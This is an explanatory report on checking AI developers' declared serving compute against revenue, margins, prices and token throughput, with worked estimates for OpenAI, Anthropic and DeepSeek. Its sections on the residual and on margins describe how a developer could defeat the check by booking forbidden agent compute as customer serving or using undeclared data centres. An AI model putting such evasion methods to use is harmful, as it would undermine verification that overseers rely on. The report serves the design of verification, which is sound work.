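# Checking declared inference compute against revenue, token volumes and prices

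## What is compared with what

Compute verification means checking what AI developers do with their computing chips. Counting the chips is not enough, because the same chips can train a new model, run an existing one for paying customers or stand idle. One cheap method is to use a developer's revenue, traffic, prices and user numbers to estimate how much computing its customers use, and compare that estimate with the amount the developer declares for serving them.

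The method would matter most under a rule about what developers may build. Suppose a government allowed a company to develop AI only as a tool that does what its users ask, and forbade it to develop autonomous agents, which pursue goals over long periods with little supervision. The company can use several hundred thousand chips and declares that most of them serve customers. Those customers pay, and the text they send and receive can be counted. A checker would try to tell from the payments and the amount of text whether the declaration is true or whether some of the chips are being used for the forbidden agents.

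### Inference, tokens and chips

A model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which chips run the model over large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Serving compute is the capacity used for customers' requests, whether or not they pay. Internal inference is inference that developers run for themselves, such as when engineers write code with the model, research agents carry out experiments, testers probe new versions, or the model produces text for training its successor. R&D compute is the capacity used for experiments, training and other research, including the internal inference that these need.

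Developers count and bill inference in tokens, which are small pieces of text or other data. A short word is often one token and a long one several. Token counts give a first idea of how large internal use can be. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. That is about a fiftieth of what Google processes monthly across all its products.

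Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel and store intermediate results for each token. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, fetching the weights and the stored results from memory again for each new token. Epoch AI finds that arithmetic speed limits prefill while memory speed limits decode, so input and output tokens use the hardware quite differently. Developers can also keep the stored results for an input that is used repeatedly, such as a long document about which a user asks several questions. These cached tokens take little compute, but a total of tokens processed may still include them.

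Chips differ too, so a checker needs a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which on paper performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts Amazon's Trainium2 chip as about two thirds of an H100e and Nvidia's newer GB200 as about two and a half. Utilisation can mean the share of a chip's theoretical speed that does useful work, or the share of hours in which the chip is busy at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first share runs from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. Because H100e measures arithmetic while decode depends on memory, two fleets of the same size in H100e may also be able to serve rather different numbers of customers.

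### The balance

Over any period, every bit of a developer's capacity goes somewhere:

total capacity = paid serving + free serving + internal inference + other R&D + idle capacity + undeclared use

All the terms are in H100e, averaged over the same period. "Other R&D" is R&D compute excluding internal inference, to avoid counting internal inference twice. Undeclared use is anything the developer does with its chips that it omits from its declaration or lists there under another name. The quality of the evidence available to an outsider varies greatly across the six terms on the right.

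| Term | What an outsider can estimate it from |
|---|---|
| Total capacity | Electrical power, spending on cloud computing, chip sales, satellite images of data centres |
| Paid serving | Revenue, prices, published token counts |
| Free serving | User numbers, published token counts |
| Internal inference | Occasional reports of staff use |
| Other R&D | Reported research spending |
| Idle capacity | Nothing direct |
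| Undeclared use | Nothing direct; only what the other terms leave over |

Total capacity is the best documented. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet, an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling in those years and the power that each type of server draws. It allowed for rounding and for the chance that the disclosed figure includes cooling and other overheads. A separate calculation used OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and the going price of a chip-hour to arrive at 1.64 million H100e. The agreement is reassuring, although the second estimate has an even wider range.

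Compute is harder to estimate for other developers. For Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Epoch AI relied on an estimate of Anthropic's power supply that OpenAI, a competitor, had written for its own investors. The result was 1.19 million H100e, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares its parent's chips with search, advertising and outside cloud customers, so Epoch AI also had to guess the laboratory's share, and the range was 1.01 to 2.55 million. All these figures describe the capacity available to a developer, with no adjustment for chips that sit idle or are only partly used.

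The comparison also depends on which hardware is counted as part of a developer's fleet. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models on their own clouds. Anthropic pays for the computing behind such sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked a fifth of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this hardware changes its figures by 10 to 25 per cent. A checker can do either but must treat capacity and demand the same way. For example, a checker who excludes Microsoft's chips from capacity must also exclude the customers served by those chips from demand.

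It makes more sense to test the serving line of the declaration alone, because it is the only line on which customers leave evidence. In principle a checker could find undeclared use by subtracting the five other terms from the total. But an outsider has almost no figures for internal inference and idle time, and only a rough estimate for R&D (about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, or some 900,000 H100e). Any error in those terms would carry over into the result.

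### The residual

The residual is declared serving compute minus the serving compute that outside evidence implies. Suppose a developer declares 500,000 H100e for serving, and a checker concludes from its revenue, token counts and user numbers that its customers, paying and free, need 350,000. The residual is the other 150,000 H100e, or 30 per cent of the declared amount, for which the checker has found no customers. That is large compared with the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its leading model of 2024.

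A little algebra separates the two things that the number mixes. Write D for declared serving, S for the capacity that customers really occupied, and E for the checker's estimate of S. Then

D − E = (D − S) + (S − E)

D − S is the capacity that the developer declared for customers but customers did not use. S − E is the checker's error. A diversion, meaning the use of compute for a purpose other than the declared one, can only be part of D − S, but the checker observes only the sum of the two, D − E.

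A gap of this kind can have many innocent causes. Some of the 150,000 may be idle, because a service needs enough chips for its busiest hour and has too many at night. Developers also order capacity long before they know their sales. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) write in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic typically contracts 12 to 18 months ahead. They compare its position to that of an airline that pays for aircraft whether or not the seats are full.

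Comparing figures from different dates can create a false gap. In Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's fleet grew from 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, the average over the year was about 900,000. A checker who estimated the compute behind the whole year's revenue and compared it with the December fleet would therefore find nearly half the chips unaccounted for, even though most of those chips had not yet arrived when the revenue was earned.

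The checker may also have overestimated the chips' output. The figure of 350,000 H100e depends on an assumption about how many tokens each one produces. If the true output is 30 per cent lower, the same traffic needs 500,000 H100e and the residual disappears. The count may also leave out some customers, most likely free ones, who don't appear in any revenue figure. Or the developer may have counted some internal inference as serving, because its staff use the public product on the same machines as everybody else.

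The same 150,000 chips could also have a suspicious explanation. The developer may be using them to train an undeclared model, to generate training data for a forbidden system, or to run agents at scale for its own purposes. It may be training agents by trial and error, which consists largely of inference and so places similar demands on the hardware to serving customers. It may be lending the chips to an affiliate that does the forbidden work. Or it may have overstated its serving needs to make room for a later diversion, and be leaving the chips idle for now. Internal inference declared as serving can be innocent or suspicious, because the entry would look the same whether a bookkeeper was careless or someone meant to hide it. How much a gap proves depends on its size relative to the errors in the estimate.

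The residual can also be negative, when customers seem to need more compute than the developer says it gives them. Then the estimate is too high, or the developer is serving people from chips it has not declared. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem from undeclared work in known ones, and this check can miss the hidden ones. If a developer serves all its customers from its declared chips and builds agents in a data centre that nobody knows about, its declared serving compute will still match what its customers need.

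### Three kinds of checker

The accuracy of this calculation depends on the data available. Outsiders, such as research groups, journalists or rival governments without inspection rights, can use disclosed power figures, satellite images, list prices, press reports of spending, and whatever token and user numbers companies choose to announce. From these they can estimate a range for the size of the chip fleet and for customer demand, but they do not know what discounts large customers get, how the fleet is divided between products, or how many chips are idle on a given day.

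A financial regulator can require audited accounts. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applying to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, so it spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure. These half-year results are unaudited, unlike the annual accounts in the same filing, and the cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not ruled on the filing's accuracy. The filing is still much more reliable than leaked figures. It also makes it harder for a developer to invent customers to explain its use of chips, because the developer would have to invent revenue too and get it past an auditor, although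 it could still invent free users without inventing revenue.

Accounts are in dollars, however, while the balance is in chips. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic gives no token volumes, no revenue or cost per token, and no figure for how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use, though the SEC can ask for more. Their figures also show that spending follows use only loosely. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute costs rose 64 per cent and its revenue rose 144 per cent. In the third, costs rose 77 per cent and revenue rose 47 per cent. Compute cost per dollar of revenue therefore fell by a third and then climbed by a fifth within six months. Part of the climb came from $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in the company's long contracts, so it reflected higher prices per chip as well as more chips. A regulator who used compute expense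 to measure how many chips were in use would have misread both quarters.

An inspector with logs can directly measure most of what would otherwise be inferred from commercial figures. Inside the data centre, the inspector can count the chips and read which jobs ran on them and for how long, which reveals idle time, staff use and research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure called compute accounting, in which inspectors would verify a registry of chip activity until too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a violation. However, the developer writes the logs. Commercial figures therefore have some value even to an inspector who has the logs, because customers, banks and cloud companies keep payment records that the developer cannot quietly edit.

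## Evidence from revenue and serving costs

Outsiders learn a developer's revenue more often than any other commercial figure, because companies like to announce it and investors sometimes leak it. To turn revenue into chips, a checker needs two more numbers. One is the serving margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers. The other is the price of keeping a chip for an hour. Then

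chips serving customers = revenue × (1 − serving margin) ÷ (price per chip-hour × hours)

A developer with revenue of $100 million a month and a serving margin of 40 per cent spends $60 million a month on serving. At $2 an hour, one chip costs $1,460 a month, so $60 million pays for about 41,000 chips. That number is an average over the month and includes idle hours.

### OpenAI from August to December 2025

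Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, made a detailed public estimate of this kind for Epoch AI. They counted everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. From these figures they estimated revenue of about $6 billion for the period. They put the cost of inference for both paying and free users at about $4 billion.

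The period lasted 127 days, or 3,048 hours. At $2 per H100e-hour, one H100e costs $6,096 for the whole period, so $4 billion pays for about 656,000 of them. A checker who took "August to December" to mean five full months would use 3,672 hours and get 545,000, which is a sixth too low.

In January 2026 Sevilla and colleagues put the inference figure at $3.2 billion, and in March they raised it to $4 billion after "new information and feedback from people familiar with the matter". The table shows how many H100e each figure implies at three prices.

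| Inference cost | At $1.50 an hour | At $2.00 an hour | At $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.2 billion (January estimate) | 700,000 | 525,000 | 420,000 |
| $4.0 billion (March estimate) | 875,000 | 656,000 | 525,000 |

At $2 an hour, the revision adds 131,000 H100e, although nothing about OpenAI's customers or chips had changed. The revised figure is also uncertain. The notes to the estimate give $4.3 billion before rounding, which would mean 705,000 H100e. Sevilla and colleagues give a 90 per cent range of 25 to 45 per cent for the margin, which corresponds to between 540,000 and 740,000 H100e at $2 an hour.

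These results are compatible with what is known about OpenAI's fleet. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate between the year-end figures given earlier, it averaged about 1.25 million H100e over the 127 days. Customers would then have used roughly half of it, which fits Epoch AI's earlier estimate that R&D took the other half. But this is weaker support than it looks, because both shares come largely from press reports about how OpenAI divided the same bill.

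The price of a chip-hour is easier to estimate than the margin, at least for 2025. Epoch AI cites an August 2025 survey in which three-year rentals cost between $1.30 and $1.60 per H100e-hour. Shorter contracts cost more. The figures already given for OpenAI, a cloud bill of $16.3 billion and an average fleet of about 900,000 H100e, imply an average price of $2.07 per H100e-hour. So $2 is a reasonable middle value.

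A price of $2 per H100e-hour would be too low for 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that prices per chip-hour had risen by about 30 per cent by May, and some later contracts cost far more than that. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, so a checker who divided the payment by $2 would estimate more than twice the capacity Google is renting. Developers also hold contracts of different ages, so the right price is the average across a developer's own contracts, which may differ a lot from the market price on any given day.

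An error in the margin changes the estimated number of chips more when the margin is high, because the formula uses one minus the margin. At a margin of 33 per cent, an error of 10 percentage points changes the estimate by about 15 per cent. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, reports that Anthropic has projected a gross margin of 77 per cent for 2028. At that margin, the same error would change the estimate by 43 per cent. Revenue will therefore be a less reliable guide to the number of chips if developers become as profitable as they hope.

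### Run-rates and booked revenue

Most published revenue figures for AI developers are annualised run-rates, usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The formula needs booked revenue, which is what the company earned over the period. The two differ widely when a company is growing fast. OpenAI ended 2025 with a run-rate of more than $20 billion but booked about $13 billion for the year, so a checker who used the run-rate would calculate about 50% more serving chips than the year's sales supported.

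Anthropic's run-rate and actual revenue diverge even faster. Its run-rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The $30 billion rate equals $7.5 billion per quarter, but Patience reports revenue of $4.8 billion for those three months. By late May the run-rate had passed $47 billion, or $23.5 billion per half-year, but the company's stock-market filing later showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half.

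Growth may not explain all of these gaps. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's revenue at $6.7 billion for the second quarter of 2026, an average of about $2.2 billion a month, and its annualised revenue for July at $40 billion, or about $3.3 billion a month. Either revenue rose unusually fast in July or the two figures measure different things. Companies seldom define the run-rates they announce, and a company could legitimately base one on its best four weeks.

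Epoch AI estimated revenue for 2023 and 2024 by fitting exponential growth curves to the run-rates in press reports and adding up the months under each curve. It allowed for an error of 30 per cent in each reported figure and about two weeks in its date. The results came within 15 per cent of other public estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. That is close enough for a rough estimate of revenue, although the other estimates may well draw on the same press reports.

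### Sales through other companies' clouds

Developers record their sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in different ways. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI has counted only the part it keeps from some partner sales, which is called net booking. Accounting rules allow both. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends on whether the developer is the principal or the agent in the sale, based on who controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

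The choice matters for compute because Anthropic also pays for the chips behind such sales, while OpenAI does not. Microsoft paid OpenAI a fifth of its revenue from these sales before 2026, but OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026 that Microsoft would no longer pay it a share.

Suppose customers buy $1 billion of AI services through a cloud in a year, and the computing behind them costs $500 million. At $2 per H100e-hour, this traffic occupies about 28,500 H100e for the year. A checker who sees only the developer's revenue and applies a 50 per cent serving margin to it gets three different estimates for the same traffic.

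| How the developer books the sales | Revenue booked | H100e implied |
|---|---|---|
| In full, as Anthropic does | $1 billion | 28,500 |
| One fifth, as OpenAI did before 2026 | $200 million | 5,700 |
| Nothing, as OpenAI has since April 2026 | $0 | 0 |

The 5,700 in the middle row is wrong however the checker defines the fleet. If the cloud company's chips count as the developer's, the answer should be 28,500. If they do not, the answer should be zero, and the checker has to subtract the $200 million from revenue before using the formula.

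These sales are large enough to matter. Anthropic paid its cloud partners a reported $360 million in revenue shares for 2025, from which Epoch AI infers that roughly $1 billion of its $4.5 billion revenue came through them. OpenAI argued in a memo that Anthropic's $30 billion run-rate in early 2026 would have been $8 billion lower under OpenAI's accounting. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its competitor look smaller, but the figure fits Epoch AI's estimate reasonably well. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models might add about 25 per cent, and at most 50 per cent, to OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's revenue has included nothing from that traffic since April 2026.

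A checker can also mistake the cloud company's cut of a sale for spending on compute. Suppose a $100 sale includes $50 of computing and a $30 cut for the cloud company. The developer keeps $20, and someone who took 20 per cent as the serving margin would infer $80 of computing, which is 60 per cent too much. Patience notes that Anthropic lists these cuts under sales and marketing, which makes the mistake easier to avoid. OpenAI similarly pays Microsoft about 20 per cent of its own revenue. Sevilla and colleagues point out that standard accounting would include this payment in the cost of sales, but they leave it out because it divides profits between the two companies and buys no computing. On $6 billion of revenue, the payment is $1.2 billion, and counting it as inference spending would overstate OpenAI's inference compute by nearly 200,000 H100e.

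### The leaked OpenAI figures

These estimates can be compared with two sets of leaked documents. Both became public through Ed Zitron, a blogger who has long argued that AI companies lose money on their customers.

The first set, published in November 2025, covers OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. Zitron reported in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference at Microsoft in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Earlier press reports had given about $2 billion for 2024 and $2.5 billion for the first half of 2025. The documents show $5.02 billion for that half. Many readers drew the conclusion in the title of The Decoder's article, *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*.

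The new figures give an odd result when put into the formula. At $2 an hour, $8.67 billion over nine months pays for about 660,000 H100e. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily through 2025, it averaged about 710,000 H100e over those months. Serving customers would then have taken more than 90% of the fleet, leaving little for research while OpenAI was training several new models.

The documents also list what OpenAI paid Microsoft under their revenue-sharing agreement. Zitron multiplied these payments by five, because Microsoft's share was 20 per cent, and concluded that OpenAI's revenue was at least $2.47 billion in 2024. Press reports put it at $3.7 billion, and he wrote that he could not reconcile the two figures. One possible reason for the gap is that Microsoft also owed OpenAI a share of some sales. If the documents list only net payments, multiplying by five understates OpenAI's revenue.

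The second set appeared in June 2026. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, and said that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents. These are the lines that matter here, in billions of dollars:

| | 2024, total | 2025, total | 2025, paid to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
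| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |

The accounts confirm press reports that OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024, and show that Zitron's minimum was a third too low. They also imply a more profitable service than the earlier documents suggested. *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, subtracts cost of revenue (the expense of delivering what a company sells) from revenue and gets gross margins of 28 per cent for 2024 and 43 per cent for 2025. If all of the $7.5 billion cost of revenue in 2025 had gone on chips, it would have paid for about 428,000 H100e on average over the year. The earlier documents implied over 200,000 more than that, for a part of the year when the fleet was smaller.

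If both sets of documents are genuine, they are consistent only if "inference" in the first set includes much more than serving customers. The amounts paid to Microsoft under cost of revenue and under sales and marketing total $6.57 billion for all of 2025, yet inference at Microsoft had already reached $8.67 billion by September. At least $2.1 billion of that inference must appear elsewhere in the accounts, and only the research and development line is large enough to hold it. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI was running models for its own research, which is internal inference. At $2 per H100e-hour, $2.1 billion would pay for about 160,000 H100e over those nine months. A checker who relied on the first set would have counted all of these chips as serving customers.

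This reading is an inference from two leaks, and other explanations are possible. Microsoft's billing records and OpenAI's accounts may use different categories or apply discounts in different places. The $6.05 billion might include OpenAI's revenue-share payments as well as computing, in which case even less of it was spent on chips and the gap is wider.

It is also unclear where OpenAI books the cost of its free users. Obsolete assumes that cost of revenue covers them. Sevilla and colleagues, who wrote before the accounts leaked, thought that OpenAI had put them under sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, because that line was far too high for a company that had spent about $300 million on marketing the year before. If OpenAI did the same for the full year, serving cost more than $7.5 billion. Even if all sales and marketing spending had gone to chips, the total would be $13.2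 billion, or about 755,000 H100e. The audited figures are therefore consistent with about 428,000 to 755,000 H100e, or fewer than 428,000 if cost of revenue includes much besides chips.

The second set of documents deserves more confidence than the first. An auditor had examined the accounts, the Financial Times checked the documents, and the revenue matches earlier reports. The documents also contradict the position of their publisher, Zitron, who had argued for years that serving customers costs OpenAI more than they pay. He discussed the data in the first set with a Financial Times reporter, to whom both companies declined to comment, and those numbers are harder to reconcile with the other evidence. But even the audited accounts are known only through extracts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of AI companies' public records, treats them as "reported, not filed".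 It adds that a company chooses how its income statement groups costs. An auditor checks that the groups follow accounting rules, but those rules do not require a company to separate chips that serve customers from chips that do research in the way a treaty inspector would want.

### Where the margin comes from

Sources give different serving margins for OpenAI in 2025. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* describes a "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models. For paying users, it rose from 56 per cent in January 2025 to 68 per cent in October, according to the January version of the estimate by Sevilla and colleagues. The accounts imply 43 per cent. Press reports gave a gross margin of 33 per cent, which Sevilla and colleagues used in their revised estimate. The table applies each margin to the $6 billion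 that OpenAI earned between August and December, at $2 an hour.

| Margin used | H100e implied |
|---|---|
| 68 per cent (paying users only) | 315,000 |
| 43 per cent (audited accounts) | 561,000 |
| 33 per cent (press reports) | 659,000 |

The lowest figure is probably the best guide to paid serving. It agrees with another report that Sevilla and colleagues cite, according to which OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025, out of more than $8 billion for inference. The $4.5 billion corresponds to about 257,000 H100e averaged over the year. Free users bring in almost no revenue, so this calculation can include them only through the developer's own cost figures. The same is true of products that cost a lot and earn little, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that Sora 2 used about $250 million of computing in late 2025 and contributed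 next to nothing to revenue. Spread over the 127 days, that would be about 41,000 H100e.

All of the margins depend on the developer's own division of its compute bill, which is a worse problem than choosing among them. Sevilla and colleagues took OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13.1 billion and its reported margin of 33 per cent, which imply inference costs of $8.8 billion for the year. They assigned $4.1 billion of this to the period they studied, in proportion to revenue, and added $200 million for networking and other equipment. Dividing the result by the price of a chip-hour converts OpenAI's margin into chips, but it adds no new evidence about how OpenAI used them, because OpenAI had to decide which chips counted as serving before it could calculate the margin.

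If the developer makes that decision dishonestly, the check fails completely. Suppose a developer has the same $6 billion of revenue over the same 127 days, and its customers actually use 500,000 H100e. Serving them costs $3.05 billion, so the true margin is 49 per cent. The developer also runs forbidden agents on another 150,000 H100e and books these as serving. This raises its reported serving cost to $3.96 billion and lowers its reported margin to 34 per cent. A checker who puts 34 per cent into the formula gets 650,000 H100e, which is what the developer declared, so the residual is zero.

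The only sign of the diversion is a margin 15 points lower than it should be. At this scale, each percentage point corresponds to nearly 10,000 H100e. To notice, an outsider would have to know the right margin to within a few points, and Sevilla and colleagues changed their own estimate by more than 15 points between January and March without anyone suspecting OpenAI of diverting compute. Comparing developers doesn't help much. Sevilla and colleagues note that Anthropic projected a margin of about 40 per cent in December 2025, but the difference from OpenAI could easily come from Anthropic's smaller free service, its cheaper chips or its prices.

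Revenue still sets some limits that do not depend on the developer's bookkeeping. A company that spent all of that $6 billion on serving could pay for 984,000 H100e at $2 an hour. If it declares more than that, it implies that it serves customers at a loss, and it can reasonably be asked to explain why. A margin of 80 per cent, which is high even for ordinary software companies, would leave enough for about 197,000. The range is very wide, but the upper limit would give some grounds for questioning a developer that declared nearly all of a large fleet as serving.

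Pressure from investors may also discourage the false entry. A company that sells shares wants to show a high margin, so it has a reason to book compute as research whenever the rules allow, whereas hiding forbidden research means booking research compute as inference. The developer in the example would have to show its investors a margin of 34 per cent when it could have shown 49, and once a company has published accounts, as Anthropic has in its stock-market filing, it cannot easily give inspectors one margin and shareholders another. A developer that cares more about the forbidden project than about its share price could still accept the lower margin. To catch it, a checker needs an estimate of serving costs that doesn't come from the developer's books, starting with the number of tokens that customers send and receive.

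## Evidence from token counts and serving speed

Token counts measure customers' traffic directly, so a checker can use them without relying on how the developer divides its costs. The conversion to chips is a single division:

chips serving customers = tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per chip

If customers send and receive 100 million tokens a second and each chip handles 5,000, the service occupies 20,000 chips. The speed per chip is hard to estimate because it depends on the model, the length of the requests, how many requests the chips handle together and which tokens the developer counts. Realistic values differ by more than a factor of ten.

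### Arithmetic and memory

To process one token, a chip performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter (weight) it uses. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which have many parts but use only a few of them on any one token, so only the active parameters count. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so one token takes about 64 billion operations. At its on-paper speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, an H100 could process nearly 31,000 of these tokens a second.

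Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, adds to this. Epoch AI gives its cost as

attention operations per token = 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

Keys and values are the results the chips store for each earlier token. Heads and layers are repeated components of the model, and the context is all the text the model takes into account. For a given model, only the context length varies, so a token at the end of a 128,000-token context needs 16 times as much attention arithmetic as one at the end of an 8,000-token context.

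Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill because all the tokens of an input share one fetch of the weights from memory. Decode needs a new fetch of the weights, keys and values for each token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed instead. A rack of chips generating an answer for one user at a time would therefore leave most of its arithmetic capacity idle.

Developers avoid this waste by batching requests. The chips fetch the weights once and use them to write one token in each of many answers. The batch size is the number of requests the chips handle together. Requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own keys and values for its text, so long contexts reduce the benefit.

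Mixtures of experts need especially large batches. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains why with the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Different users' tokens activate different parts, so the chips may have to fetch nearly the whole model to serve a large batch, and it takes many more users to keep the amount fetched per user low. A developer with few customers may therefore need more chips per customer than one with many.

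Larger batches also make each user wait longer. *InferenceX Articles*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, describe this as a trade-off between total output and the rate at which a single user receives tokens. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off mathematically, searching over batch sizes and ways of splitting a model across chips to find the fastest speed per user at each cost per token. Developers now sell access at different speeds. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers up to 2.5 times the usual speed through the API, the interface that lets customers' own software use a model. A fast token probably takes more chip time than an ordinary one, but a total token count doesn't distinguish between them.

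### A model of one rack

In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce if they all served only Kimi K2.6. It counted Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, of which there were about 3.4 million at the end of 2025. These chips belong to the Blackwell generation and work in racks of 72. One GB200 rack performs up to 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and moves up to 576 terabytes a second to and from memory. Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each, so the rack needs about 0.87 milliseconds to read them from memory once.

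Epoch AI's basic request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For a batch of B such requests, the rack needs these times, in milliseconds:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

For a batch of 100 requests (B = 100), prefill takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of data movement, while decode takes 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and 918 milliseconds of data movement. Because the two stages mainly use different parts of the hardware, developers overlap them, starting the next batch's prefill on the idle arithmetic units while the memory is busy with decode. The time per batch in milliseconds is then the longer of the total arithmetic time (1.5 × B) and the total data movement time (869 + 0.5 × B).

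By this formula, a rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second at a batch size of 100 and about 667,000 at 869. Above 869, the rack's arithmetic speed is the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down. With a 25,000-token input, the rack reaches that limit at a batch size of only 130.

Another common technique is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

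The study then compared its theory with 111 speed tests of Kimi K2.5, a model of almost the same design, from SemiAnalysis' public test collection. The theory fit the tests best when it assumed that the chips reached 65 per cent of their on-paper arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds for each token. These corrections lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from over 600,000 output tokens a second to 400,000.

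The table shows the results for all 3.4 million chips and three request lengths. The two columns on the right give the results in H100e, counting each chip as 2.5 H100e.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens a second, all chips | Output tokens a second per H100e | All tokens a second per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 2,400 | 21,000 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 700 | 18,000 |
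| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 60 | 7,600 |

Output tokens per chip fall by a factor of 40 from the shortest requests to the longest, while input and output tokens combined fall by a factor of less than three. So if a checker doesn't know how long the requests are, a count of all tokens is a much better guide to the number of chips than a count of output tokens alone. This holds only if the chips process every input token afresh, as Epoch AI assumed.

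The speeds are less certain than the pattern. Before the corrections, the theory overestimated the tested speeds by a factor of five on average, although it was more accurate for the fastest tests. The largest tests also used far fewer chips than a full rack. The results apply to one open model, and the developers most relevant to a treaty don't publish the size of their models.

Epoch AI also compared supply with demand and found that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while token counts have been growing about tenfold. If demand outruns supply, developers will have few idle chips, and idleness will become a less convincing explanation for a large residual. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), gave a sign of this in July, when he told investors on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company was still short of capacity.

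### One day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek published data that can be used to test the conversion on a working service. The data include the tokens, chips and costs for its V3 and R1 models over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, and cover its website, app and API.

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion, of which 342 billion were cached |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
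| Chips in use, average | 1,814 |
| Chips in use, peak | 2,224 |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $87,072 |
| Revenue if every token had earned R1's list price | $562,027 |

The chip numbers are based on Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, which reports an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, with eight H800 chips in each. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has slower links to other chips but the same 8-bit speed, so it counts as one H100e.

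The speed per chip depends heavily on which tokens go into the count:

| Tokens counted | Tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|
| All input and output | 4,950 |
| Excluding cached input | 2,770 |
| Output only | 1,070 |

All three apply to the same chips on the same day. A checker who divided a total that included cached tokens by the output-only speed would estimate 8,400 chips, more than four times the true number.

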